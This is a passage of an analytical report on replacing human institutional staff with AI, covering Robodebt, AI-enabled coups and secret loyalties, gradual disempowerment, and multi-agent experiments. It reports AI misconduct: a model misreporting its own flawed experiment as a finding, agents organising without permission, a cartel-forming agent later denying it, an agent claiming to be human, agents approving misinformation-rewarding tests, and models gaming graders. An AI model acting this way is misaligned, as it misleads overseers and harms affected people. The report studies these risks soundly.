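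The trade-off objection is weaker against Patel's firm than against an automated state. A company can express most of its choices in money, and customers and competitors eventually show whether it chose well. Patel relies on this outside test to keep even a very large AI firm in touch with reality. Once a company's owners have decided how much risk to take and how long to wait for a profit, human delay and error may account for much of its waste. A welfare agency has no comparable test, and the people who use it, pay for it and work for it disagree about what counts as success. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for a parcel company than for the Work Projects Administration.

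## What human members contribute

Human delay, error and self-interest do an institution considerable harm, but it would not necessarily be better off without its people. In the notation used earlier, replacing them with an AI helps only if the harm they do, *c*, is greater than *b* − *b′*, the part of their contribution that the AI would fail to supply. The four-premise argument works only if *b* − *b′* is close to zero.

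People might contribute in at least three ways. Staff can notice when a rule gives absurd results. They can refuse a wrongful order or tell outsiders about it. An institution that needs people's labour, taxes or military service also has a reason to treat them tolerably.

### Robodebt

Australian law bases many welfare payments on what the recipient earned in each fortnight, but employers report wages to the tax office by the year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the two sets of records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year its compliance officers read the 20,000 or so most suspicious files and contacted the recipients. If that didn't explain the mismatch, they required the employer to supply more detailed pay records before deciding whether to raise a debt.

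In 2015 the department began to replace this with the scheme now known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later reconstructed what happened, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview. A computer compared the records and asked recipients to explain any discrepancy online. When recipients did not answer, or confirmed the yearly total without knowing how the department would use it, the computer divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then treated the average as the person's actual income and calculated a debt from it.

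Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the computer averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, she appears to have been overpaid A$425 in each fortnight on benefit, or A$5,525 in all. A 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing. Under the old system, an officer could have resolved the discrepancy with a phone call.

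The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the package of measures containing the plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. Some went to addresses people had left years before. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of everyone who had gone through the online system.

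In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish that a debt existed. The government then repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the scheme saved about A$406 million, less than a tenth of what the government had budgeted, and cost A$971 million to run and dismantle. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* lists additional compensation of A$112 million in earlier damages and A$475 million in a new settlement. A court approved the new settlement in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In all, redress came to about A$2.4 billion, most of it in cancelled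 and refunded debts. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

### Warnings from the staff

The department had evidence against averaging before the scheme began. In 2014 its analysts compared averaged debts with debts officers had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new law.

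Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the new process could not collect the information an officer needed to work out a debt. According to the Attorney-General's Department, she told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and then her director. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of her department, who assured all staff by email the same day that the way the department assessed income had not changed. The commission found that the head of the department failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

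Others had no more success. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and the department corrected those cases but went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, which made them easier to ignore. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, asked for permission to get outside legal advice, and her superiors refused. A more senior colleague agreed to it in July 2018, and in August the law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised, and the scheme ran for another year.

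The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. This is right about the scale of the harm, since officers working by hand could never have raised so many false debts so fast. But staff were involved for much of the scheme. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, they ran a manual version that also relied on averaging. In early 2017 the minister restored a manual step before the computer could average anyone's income, and over the next three financial years the department still used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts. Before 2015, officers had protected claimants because their job was to find out what someone had really earned, and they could demand that information from an employer. Claimants get very little protection from an officer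 whose job is to approve the average.

People also wrote the rule and hid its faults. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not. The NACC found that one had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. So Robodebt is evidence of a large *b* among the compliance officers and a large *c* among some of their superiors.

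Robodebt is weaker evidence about strong AI, because the software only applied a fixed rule. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission describing it as "extremely rigid". A system that could read payslips and write to employers could have properly investigated all 866,857 cases, which the department never had enough officers to do. Its *b′* for this work might be higher than *b*. But the projected savings depended on averaging, so the people who ordered the scheme would have had a motive to tell a more capable system to average too. If it had objected, as Taylor did, they could have changed its instructions. They could only keep ignoring Taylor, and the commission was later able to find her emails.

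Michigan made a similar change in October 2013, when its unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It could also spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period, and it could find people guilty of fraud for not answering a questionnaire in time. The state then demanded the benefits back, along with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that, when the state reviewed its findings of fraud, 85 per cent of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong. (An earlier review of 22,427 cases produced the better-known figure of 93 per cent.) Where an employee had taken some part, 44 per cent of 22,589 findings were wrong. The agency may have sent its staff different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't measure exactly what they contributed. They probably caught many mistakes, but they still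 let through far too many.

### Bias and bribery

An official who is free to bend a bad rule for a claimant is also free to treat her unfairly under a good one. In *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2015), the political scientists Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller emailed more than 7,000 local election officials across the United States with simple questions about voting. Officials were less likely to answer when the sender had a Latino name, and the answers they sent were worse. No rule told them to do this. The rules left them some discretion over how to respond, and a voter who got no reply could not have known why.

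Discretion also lets officials demand bribes. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009), Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron sent observers on 304 lorry journeys in the Indonesian province of Aceh. The observers saw drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments, mostly to police and soldiers at checkpoints and to staff at weigh stations. A weigh station that fined overloaded lorries automatically would have served the public better than one whose staff could choose not to fine them.

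Whether human judgement improves on a rule therefore depends on the rule and on who is judging. Averaging was wrong for anyone whose income varied, so almost any honest officer would have improved on it. The rules about how to register to vote were clear, and the officials' freedom mostly let them act on prejudice. AI systems can be prejudiced too, but they are easier to test. An auditor can send one the same question under a thousand different names in an afternoon, whereas White and her colleagues needed a national experiment to detect the pattern among officials.

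### Why seizing power takes many people

A coup needs people to drive the tanks, arrest the ministers, run the television station and staff the ministries the next morning. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this need for cooperation has long protected states from small groups that want to seize power. They argue that advanced AI could remove that need, because plotters would not have to persuade soldiers and officials to help if machines could do their work.

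They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive could have AI systems built to be personally loyal, and use them to replace staff who are loyal to the law. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty that survives when other institutions, including armies, adopt it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's, and use them for the strategy, persuasion and hacking that a coup requires. All three could happen without an AI disobeying, because the danger comes from its obedience to the wrong person.

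South Korea showed how much reluctant subordinates can matter. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and 190 of them voted to end martial law within three hours of the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the quick vote was possible because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police acted passively. Autonomous weapons ordered to keep everyone out would have carried out the order without delay, unless their makers had designed them to do otherwise.

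*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that security forces restrain a government even when nobody is plotting. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its police and soldiers, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police.

### Obedient officials

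The history of state crimes makes this safeguard look weak. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged Germans, few of them fanatics. In July 1942 their commander told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village, but offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. More men dropped out or avoided shooting once the killing began, but the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day and went on to take part in the deaths of at least 83,000.

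Other officials never saw a victim. The historian Raul Hilberg found that the German railways charged the ordinary third-class fare for deportation trains, and half fare for children under ten. The clerks who calculated those fares applied a general rule without regard to the person, as Weber described.

Refusals often fail because an operation can go ahead without everyone available. If it needs *m* of the *n* people available, it fails only when more than *n* − *m* of them refuse. If the massacre at Józefów needed 300 of the 500 men, then 201 would have had to refuse to prevent it. Twelve men refused, which spared their own consciences but saved none of the victims.

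Exposure needs far fewer people. If each of 200 people who know a secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. But exposure only helps if someone acts on it. Newspapers were widely reporting false Robodebt bills by January 2017, and the scheme lasted almost three more years.

Subordinates seem to protect better against a coup than against the crimes of an established government. In the first hours of a coup, nobody knows who will be in charge tomorrow, so a colonel who delays may end up on the winning side. A few well-placed doubters can then decide the outcome. Under a secure government, anyone who refuses an order takes a personal risk, and a replacement usually carries it out. Leaders of such governments also have years to promote the loyal and dismiss the rest.

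AI could provide more of this protection than people do, or none of it. A developer could train a model to refuse to help with a massacre. If the training worked, every copy would refuse, compared with a dozen men out of 500. If the training failed or somebody removed it, no copy would. The result depends on whoever controls the training, which is why Davidson and his co-authors worry about secret loyalties. A dictator who relies on people has to win over thousands of them. Most may give in, but he can't change them all at once, as he could by retraining a model.

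### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make a wider argument about people who never have to refuse anything, because the institutions around them need their work. The argument covers whole economies, cultures and states, which are larger than institutions in this report's sense. They make six claims.

1. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
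2. People keep them aligned in two ways. *Explicit* control consists of deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. *Implicit* alignment comes from the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both become weaker.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one spreads. An industry can use its wealth to influence politicians and then use the new laws to become wealthier.
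6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps even to feed themselves.

People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee, though no one who supplies it has to care about them. They can buy it because they have money, which most of them have because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and pay for labour has taken about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments have a similar motive to keep people healthy, educated and productive, because they depend on those people's taxes.

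People's explicit control over institutions also depends on those institutions needing them. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers' labor, and a boycott only if the customers have money to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even elections are vulnerable, because a government with automated police and revenue from AI companies would lose little by ignoring the result. Society as a whole could stop responding to its members even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

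Taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income would keep people fed, but it would also make citizens depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. The paper finds no remedy and says that nobody has a convincing plan.

Consumer choice may be a poor substitute. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more approval than average. If companies train their assistants on such ratings, people's explicit choices will push the assistants toward this kind of distortion.

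### Dependence without good treatment

Kulveit and colleagues observe that implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. This also makes the theory hard to test. The closest test is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or other exports and needs little tax from its people, and which they cite as an example of a government that can ignore its citizens. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this pattern in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that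 institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, at least for half a century and in a country where most people still work and pay tax.

A more basic objection is that institutions have often depended completely on people they treated appallingly. Planters in the American South could not have grown cotton without enslaved workers, and they used whips and patrols to get the labour they needed. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, labour became scarce across the continent. Wages rose in England, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tied their peasants to the land. People who were needed had reason to expect good treatment only where they could also leave or refuse.

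A state that depends on people has a motive to make them obedient as well as useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes public education to states' need for capable citizens, citing the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil conflict in order to teach obedience.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have committed atrocities while relying on human labour. They reply that people in such systems still had some influence, and that the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. This is weak protection, because people could remain enslaved for generations before a collapse. It is still better than none, because a government that doesn't need people could fail to meet their basic needs indefinitely.

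Modern welfare states also support people whose work they do not need. The American disability programme pays people because they can no longer earn a living. Implicit alignment explains this fairly well, since recipients had to pay in while they worked, and today's workers support the scheme because they may need it themselves. It does not explain the care that states give to people severely disabled from birth. Votes, families and ordinary decency must explain some of that care.

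The third claim therefore seems right in a narrower form. AI would take bargaining power away from people who now have some, including most workers in democracies, but people who never had any would lose little. How much would be lost depends on how well laws and habits survive without bargaining power to support them, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

### Expertise and apprenticeship

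In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), the law professors Hartzog and Silbey make the most sweeping case against removing people. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities and a free press. An institution, in their view, is the set of norms of a field such as medicine or education, and hospitals and colleges are the organisations that put those norms into practice. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz sets out their three charges in a review for the online law journal Jotwell. They argue that AI erodes expertise, because people who hand over their thinking stop passing on what they know. They also argue that it short-circuits decisions by removing the points at which somebody might reflect, object or change course, and that it isolates people, who lose the habit of dealing with one another.

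Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, asks in a published response what they are comparing AI with. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have long been fragile and ineffective, he notes, but they describe them as they are supposed to work. Someone who can't afford a lawyer does not choose between an imperfect AI and a competent lawyer. The real choice is between an imperfect AI and no help at all. Perlman wants people to examine particular uses of AI in particular institutions, with the existing failures counted on the other side. (He discloses that he supplied nearly all the points and that Claude helped to draft the text.)

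Horwitz finds this question somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care more about how institutions hold together than about what they produce. He instead questions whether AI is the cause of institutional decline. He argues that commitment to roles and rules was fading before these systems arrived, and on this view AI speeds up a decline that people had already begun. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when the publisher gave way to reporters who objected to a decision by the opinion editor, whose section was separate from theirs.

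Perlman's question is the right one for an agency deciding whether to automate a task, but "death sentence" is far stronger than the evidence supports. Australia's old compliance system, for example, was accurate but reached only a small fraction of the mismatched files. The charge about expertise is harder to answer by comparing outputs, because the loss may show only when the automated system fails, and the agency can't quickly get back the experienced officers it let go. When Robodebt's online system failed, the department had to bring in many short-contract and labour-hire workers to deal with the enquiries. Some staff told the commission that they felt unprepared for callers in distress, including people who spoke of suicide.

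## Whether a strong AI would be an institution

Premise 4 is that a strong AI would do an institution's work with fewer human parts. For cognitive work, this is nearly true by definition. But it doesn't follow that a strong AI would be a more powerful kind of institution, as the argument concludes. For example, a spreadsheet does sums that once took a roomful of clerks, but we would learn little about how spreadsheets fail by studying the history of accounts departments.

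People who compare AI with institutions may have any of three things in mind. A strong AI could be a single mind that replaces an organisation. It could be an *AI organisation*, meaning several AI agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. Or it could be a social technology, like a library or a market, through which people use one another's knowledge.

If a strong AI took over the disability programme as a single mind, it would have the whole programme in view, so no instruction could get garbled between offices. It would go wrong as an individual does, and one mistaken belief about back pain would affect every claimant with that condition. An AI organisation might assign one agent to the medical records, another to assessing what the applicant can still do, and a third to checking the result. The agents would have to pass work to one another, so some faults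 of human offices should return, and testing each agent separately would not reveal them all. If the AI were a social technology, an examiner would still decide the claim, but could use it to consult what thousands of doctors, lawyers and earlier examiners had written. The results would then depend on who owned the system, who used it and what it left out.

### Models as libraries and markets

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans set out the social-technology view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025. They think the debate about whether large models are intelligent agents is misconceived. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The model summarises what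 these people wrote and lets the user rearrange it. A market price similarly summarises the circumstances of countless producers and buyers, who don't need to know about one another's business. They suspect that people take models for agents because stories have always passed on information through invented characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and they call chatbots the successors of these characters.

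This view highlights problems that are easy to miss when AI is described as a single mind. One is a conflict over money. Writers want cheap distribution and distributors want cheap writing, and this conflict sharpens when a few companies own models trained on nearly everyone's work. Another is uniformity, because a model works best in the situations that are most common in its training data. On this view, the opposite is also possible, since models with different perspectives could debate one another and combine their ideas, forming a kind of AI organisation.

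The article's account of what AI systems can't do is out of date. It said that all such systems were very far from the human ability to act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals. The Anthropic model that tried to trick a software maintainer was acting on its surroundings and adjusting to them. The article treated AI agents as something that might exist in the future, but by late 2026 they are ordinary products.

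A system can be both a social technology and an agent. A ministry lets citizens use one another's knowledge, and it can also be a group agent. Similarly, a model can get its knowledge from other people's writing and still pursue a goal. The social-technology view describes well where that knowledge comes from and what happens when an examiner uses the model to look something up. It works much less well for an agent that decides the claim by itself. Where the view does fit, the model isn't an institution because, like a library catalogue, it has no roles or rules of its own. The institution is the agency that uses the model or the company that owns it.

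### One model in place of a staff

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried to automate itself to test whether one model can replace an organisation. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each also had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task without human help.

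Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements on average. That is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised such work from an employee. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its own set-up. Fable drew a chart too cluttered to be useful, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Epoch had already removed the task of drawing basic charts from the test because Fable usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

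Newer models did not change the result in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. AI scores on other tests of paid work are low but rising fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a test of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation. When the centre launched the test, the best AI agent did 2.5 per cent of the projects at least as well as a paid professional. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent.

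No current model can replace even a small research group on its own. This is weak evidence about strong AI, since a system that fails such tasks is not yet a strong AI. The test was also harder than ordinary office work in one respect, because people in an office can ask a colleague or hand in a second draft.

Many users now also have a model work with other models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects users' opinions of GPT-6.2 Astra. Several find it superb at hard problems, but Mowshowitz thinks it is poor at working out what the user wanted. Some users therefore talk to another company's model, which passes the hard parts to Astra. One advises telling the main AI to watch Astra and keep it "out of the weeds". Offices manage brilliant but difficult specialists in much the same way. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems,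 reported in August 2026 that AI agents had also organised themselves without permission.

The most ambitious systems of late 2026 are therefore best described as AI organisations. A stronger model could do more alone, but people would probably still divide a large enough job. Even a very fast system would take a long time to decide a million disability claims one after another, so its owner would run many copies in parallel. Something would then have to share out the files, keep the copies to one standard and hear appeals, which would require the roles and rules of an institution. Whether the system behaved like one mind or like an office would depend on how much information each copy had about the others' work.

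### A simulated consultancy and software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model working alone and working as an organisation, on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models.

Researchers gave ten tasks to a simulated consultancy whose managers, specialists and "interns" were all AI agents. The agents emailed one another until a communication director wrote a proposal for the client. The researchers based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wanted to make more money from its loans. Countrywide Financial had done this by charging minority borrowers higher rates and fees, and paid $335 million to settle the resulting case.

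The other two tasks went to a simulated software team. A project manager split up the work, and coding agents wrote the parts and approved one another's code. One task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles and attracts as many views as possible. The researchers had mixed in false stories and given them more views on average than true ones.

The other software task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A quarter of the patients had sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. If discharging a patient costs 1 unit, a program that made no mistakes would spend an average of 2.75 units per patient, and one that treated everybody would spend 8. One that treated nobody would spend only 1, so a team that cared only about cost would let patients die.

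For comparison, the researchers gave each task to a single agent. In the consultancy tasks, they also gave the agent the list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion between them before writing its proposal, so role-play alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In the software tasks, they allowed it extra rounds of work. An AI grader scored each proposal's business value by the criteria of a consulting competition, and its ethics by criteria adapted from the "constitution", Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers scored the software by running it on new data.

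With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. To check the AI grader, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing where each came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72. The AI grader's scores were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat wider gap. The raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics or law.

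Single agents refused more of the requests, and a refusal received a perfect score for ethics, but this explains only about 22 per cent of the gap in ethics scores. The rest remained in a comparison of only the proposals that did what the client had asked.

In its request, the bank said that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minorities who extended their loans, refinanced them or paid late fees. One agent working alone declined to target vulnerable people and suggested clearer fees and financial education instead. The grader gave it 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000, and offering new loans to people who seemed about to pay off their old ones. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns,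 which became, in the proposal, a plan to document good business reasons in case regulators asked.

### Narrow tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why this happened. One cause was the division of work. When a manager splits a project into parts, a limit on the whole project is lost unless the manager writes it into each part. Agents with broad roles did raise ethical concerns, but agents that made financial projections or searched the web did their part without considering ethics. In a project like the bank's, one agent might list postcodes by income, another might forecast revenue from late fees and a third might draft an advertisement. Each is an ordinary office task, and only someone who sees all three together can recognize the harm.

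The news task had a similar result. Of 50 single agents, 30 combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone. In the sepsis task, dividing the work made the teams' solutions less ethical, but it also let teams try a wider range of methods than single agents did, which helped them find cheaper solutions.

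The other cause was that objections had no effect. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails about ethics and then left the senders out of later emails. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mostly from those who had cooperated. Colleen Taylor's superiors treated her warnings about Robodebt in much the same way. Even if a developer trains every agent to refuse harmful work, as Anthropic tries to, an organisation made up of those agents can still continue the work without the ones that refuse.

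The software agents approved bad work because they were too polite, not because they were too busy. One wrote a test that rewarded misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second had written a more balanced program for ranking articles, which conflicted with the test, but it approved the test without mentioning the conflict. Other reviewers ran the existing tests and approved whatever passed. The researchers suggest that a reviewer can make matters worse, because each agent may assume that ethics is another agent's responsibility. Psychologists have long observed this in groups of people and call it diffusion of responsibility. Training for helpfulness also contributed, since agents tended to add a caveat to another agent's bad idea instead of rejecting it.

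Teams of AI agents can fail for reasons similar to those that make human teams fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues traced failures to unclear specifications, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking of the result. A team can have these problems even if every member is good at its own job.

### How far the result extends

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 designs for the consultancy, each with between 3 and 16 agents and with a strict hierarchy, a central hub or neither. The ethics gap did not depend strongly on the number of agents or how they were organised. They also told some of the agents to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents in an otherwise well-behaved organisation lowered its ethics score without a matching commercial gain.

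Changing the model made a much bigger difference. The table shows the organisations' average score minus the single agents' average score for Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten requests) | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
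| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between organisations and single agents almost closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. The organisations' business advantage almost disappeared as well, which suggests that much of it had come from doing things a single agent would not do. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Despite the averages, a few Opus 4.5 organisations still made proposals with very low ethics scores in response to two of the consultancy requests, about a car factory and an election.

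Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation. GPT-5-mini's organisations often did worse at business than a single agent, because the agents failed to send their emails or formatted them wrongly. The researchers also graded OpenAI's models by OpenAI's own published standard, and found differences in only some of the scenarios.

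The experiment shows that a developer can't reliably infer how an AI organisation will behave from tests of one member, since a single clear counterexample is enough to establish this. It doesn't show that AI organisations are always less ethical than their members. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 gives some reason to expect smaller gaps in newer Claude models, but the result on the news task is a reason not to count on it.

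### Businesses run by AI

Companies have also put AI agents in charge of real shops. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius sell snacks and merchandise in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius at first lost money, let employees talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

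Anthropic then appointed a manager, as many owners would. The manager was another AI agent, named Seymour Cash. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* reports that Cash reduced discounts by 80 per cent and halved the number of free items. But refunds tripled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused. At night the two agents sometimes drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". A supervisor is useful mainly for noticing what the subordinate misses, and a supervisor that is just as eager to please people will miss much of the same.

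Procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic gave Claudius better records of its customers and stock, and prompted it to check its costs before quoting a price. Prices rose and promised delivery times got longer, but both became realistic. An AI agent that was making hasty decisions with incomplete information needed procedures too. This counts against one reading of premise 3, which is that offices need forms and checklists because people are forgetful and soft-hearted.

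Another trial, at the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025, also had an AI shopkeeper and an AI chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel* lists a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish among the purchases that ruined the business, which had started with $1,000. The reporters also contributed to its failure by persuading the agent to give away its stock.

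Agents do far better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending business for a year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra finishes with about $15,500 on average, and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. In a version where several AI-run machines compete at one location, the older Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. It was instructed to maximise profit but had no salary or bonus to earn.

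Real shops run by AI agents in 2026 have had mixed results. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The rent alone, at $7,500 a month, would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a reporter's account from September, which describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes its first two weeks favorably. Curiosity could explain the café's early trade, and many shops with human managers also lose money in their first year.

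Luna's shop is an institution, but it would also be one under a human manager, because it has a lease, staff and an owner liable for its debts. The trial replaced the manager with an AI and kept people for the physical work, so it shows what happens when AI takes over one role, but not how an organisation without any people would behave.

### Faults that remain without people

An institution with AI members would be free of the faults that come from members having bodies or careers, but the faults that come from dividing up work are harder to remove. A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who could write to each other. Shen and colleagues' largest consultancies, with 16 agents, have 120 such pairs, and an organisation of a thousand has 499,500. No member can read everything the others write and still do its own job, so somebody has to decide what each member will not see.

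AI agents read much faster than people, so they can take in more information. A careful designer could also attach the full brief, including its ethical limits, to every sub-task. This would make omissions rarer, but a large enough organisation would still have some. Even perfect communication can't pass on what the manager never thought to include. Garbled messages may therefore cause less of Williamson's control loss among AI agents than among people, but missing messages may still cause it.

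Checking AI agents' work remains a weak point for similar reasons. A second agent adds little if it defers to the first or makes the same mistakes. Agents can also learn to satisfy whoever measures their work, as Chinese provincial officials did with their growth figures. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. The officials wanted promotion, but a model can learn this behavior without any such ambition because training can directly reward whatever the grader rates highly.

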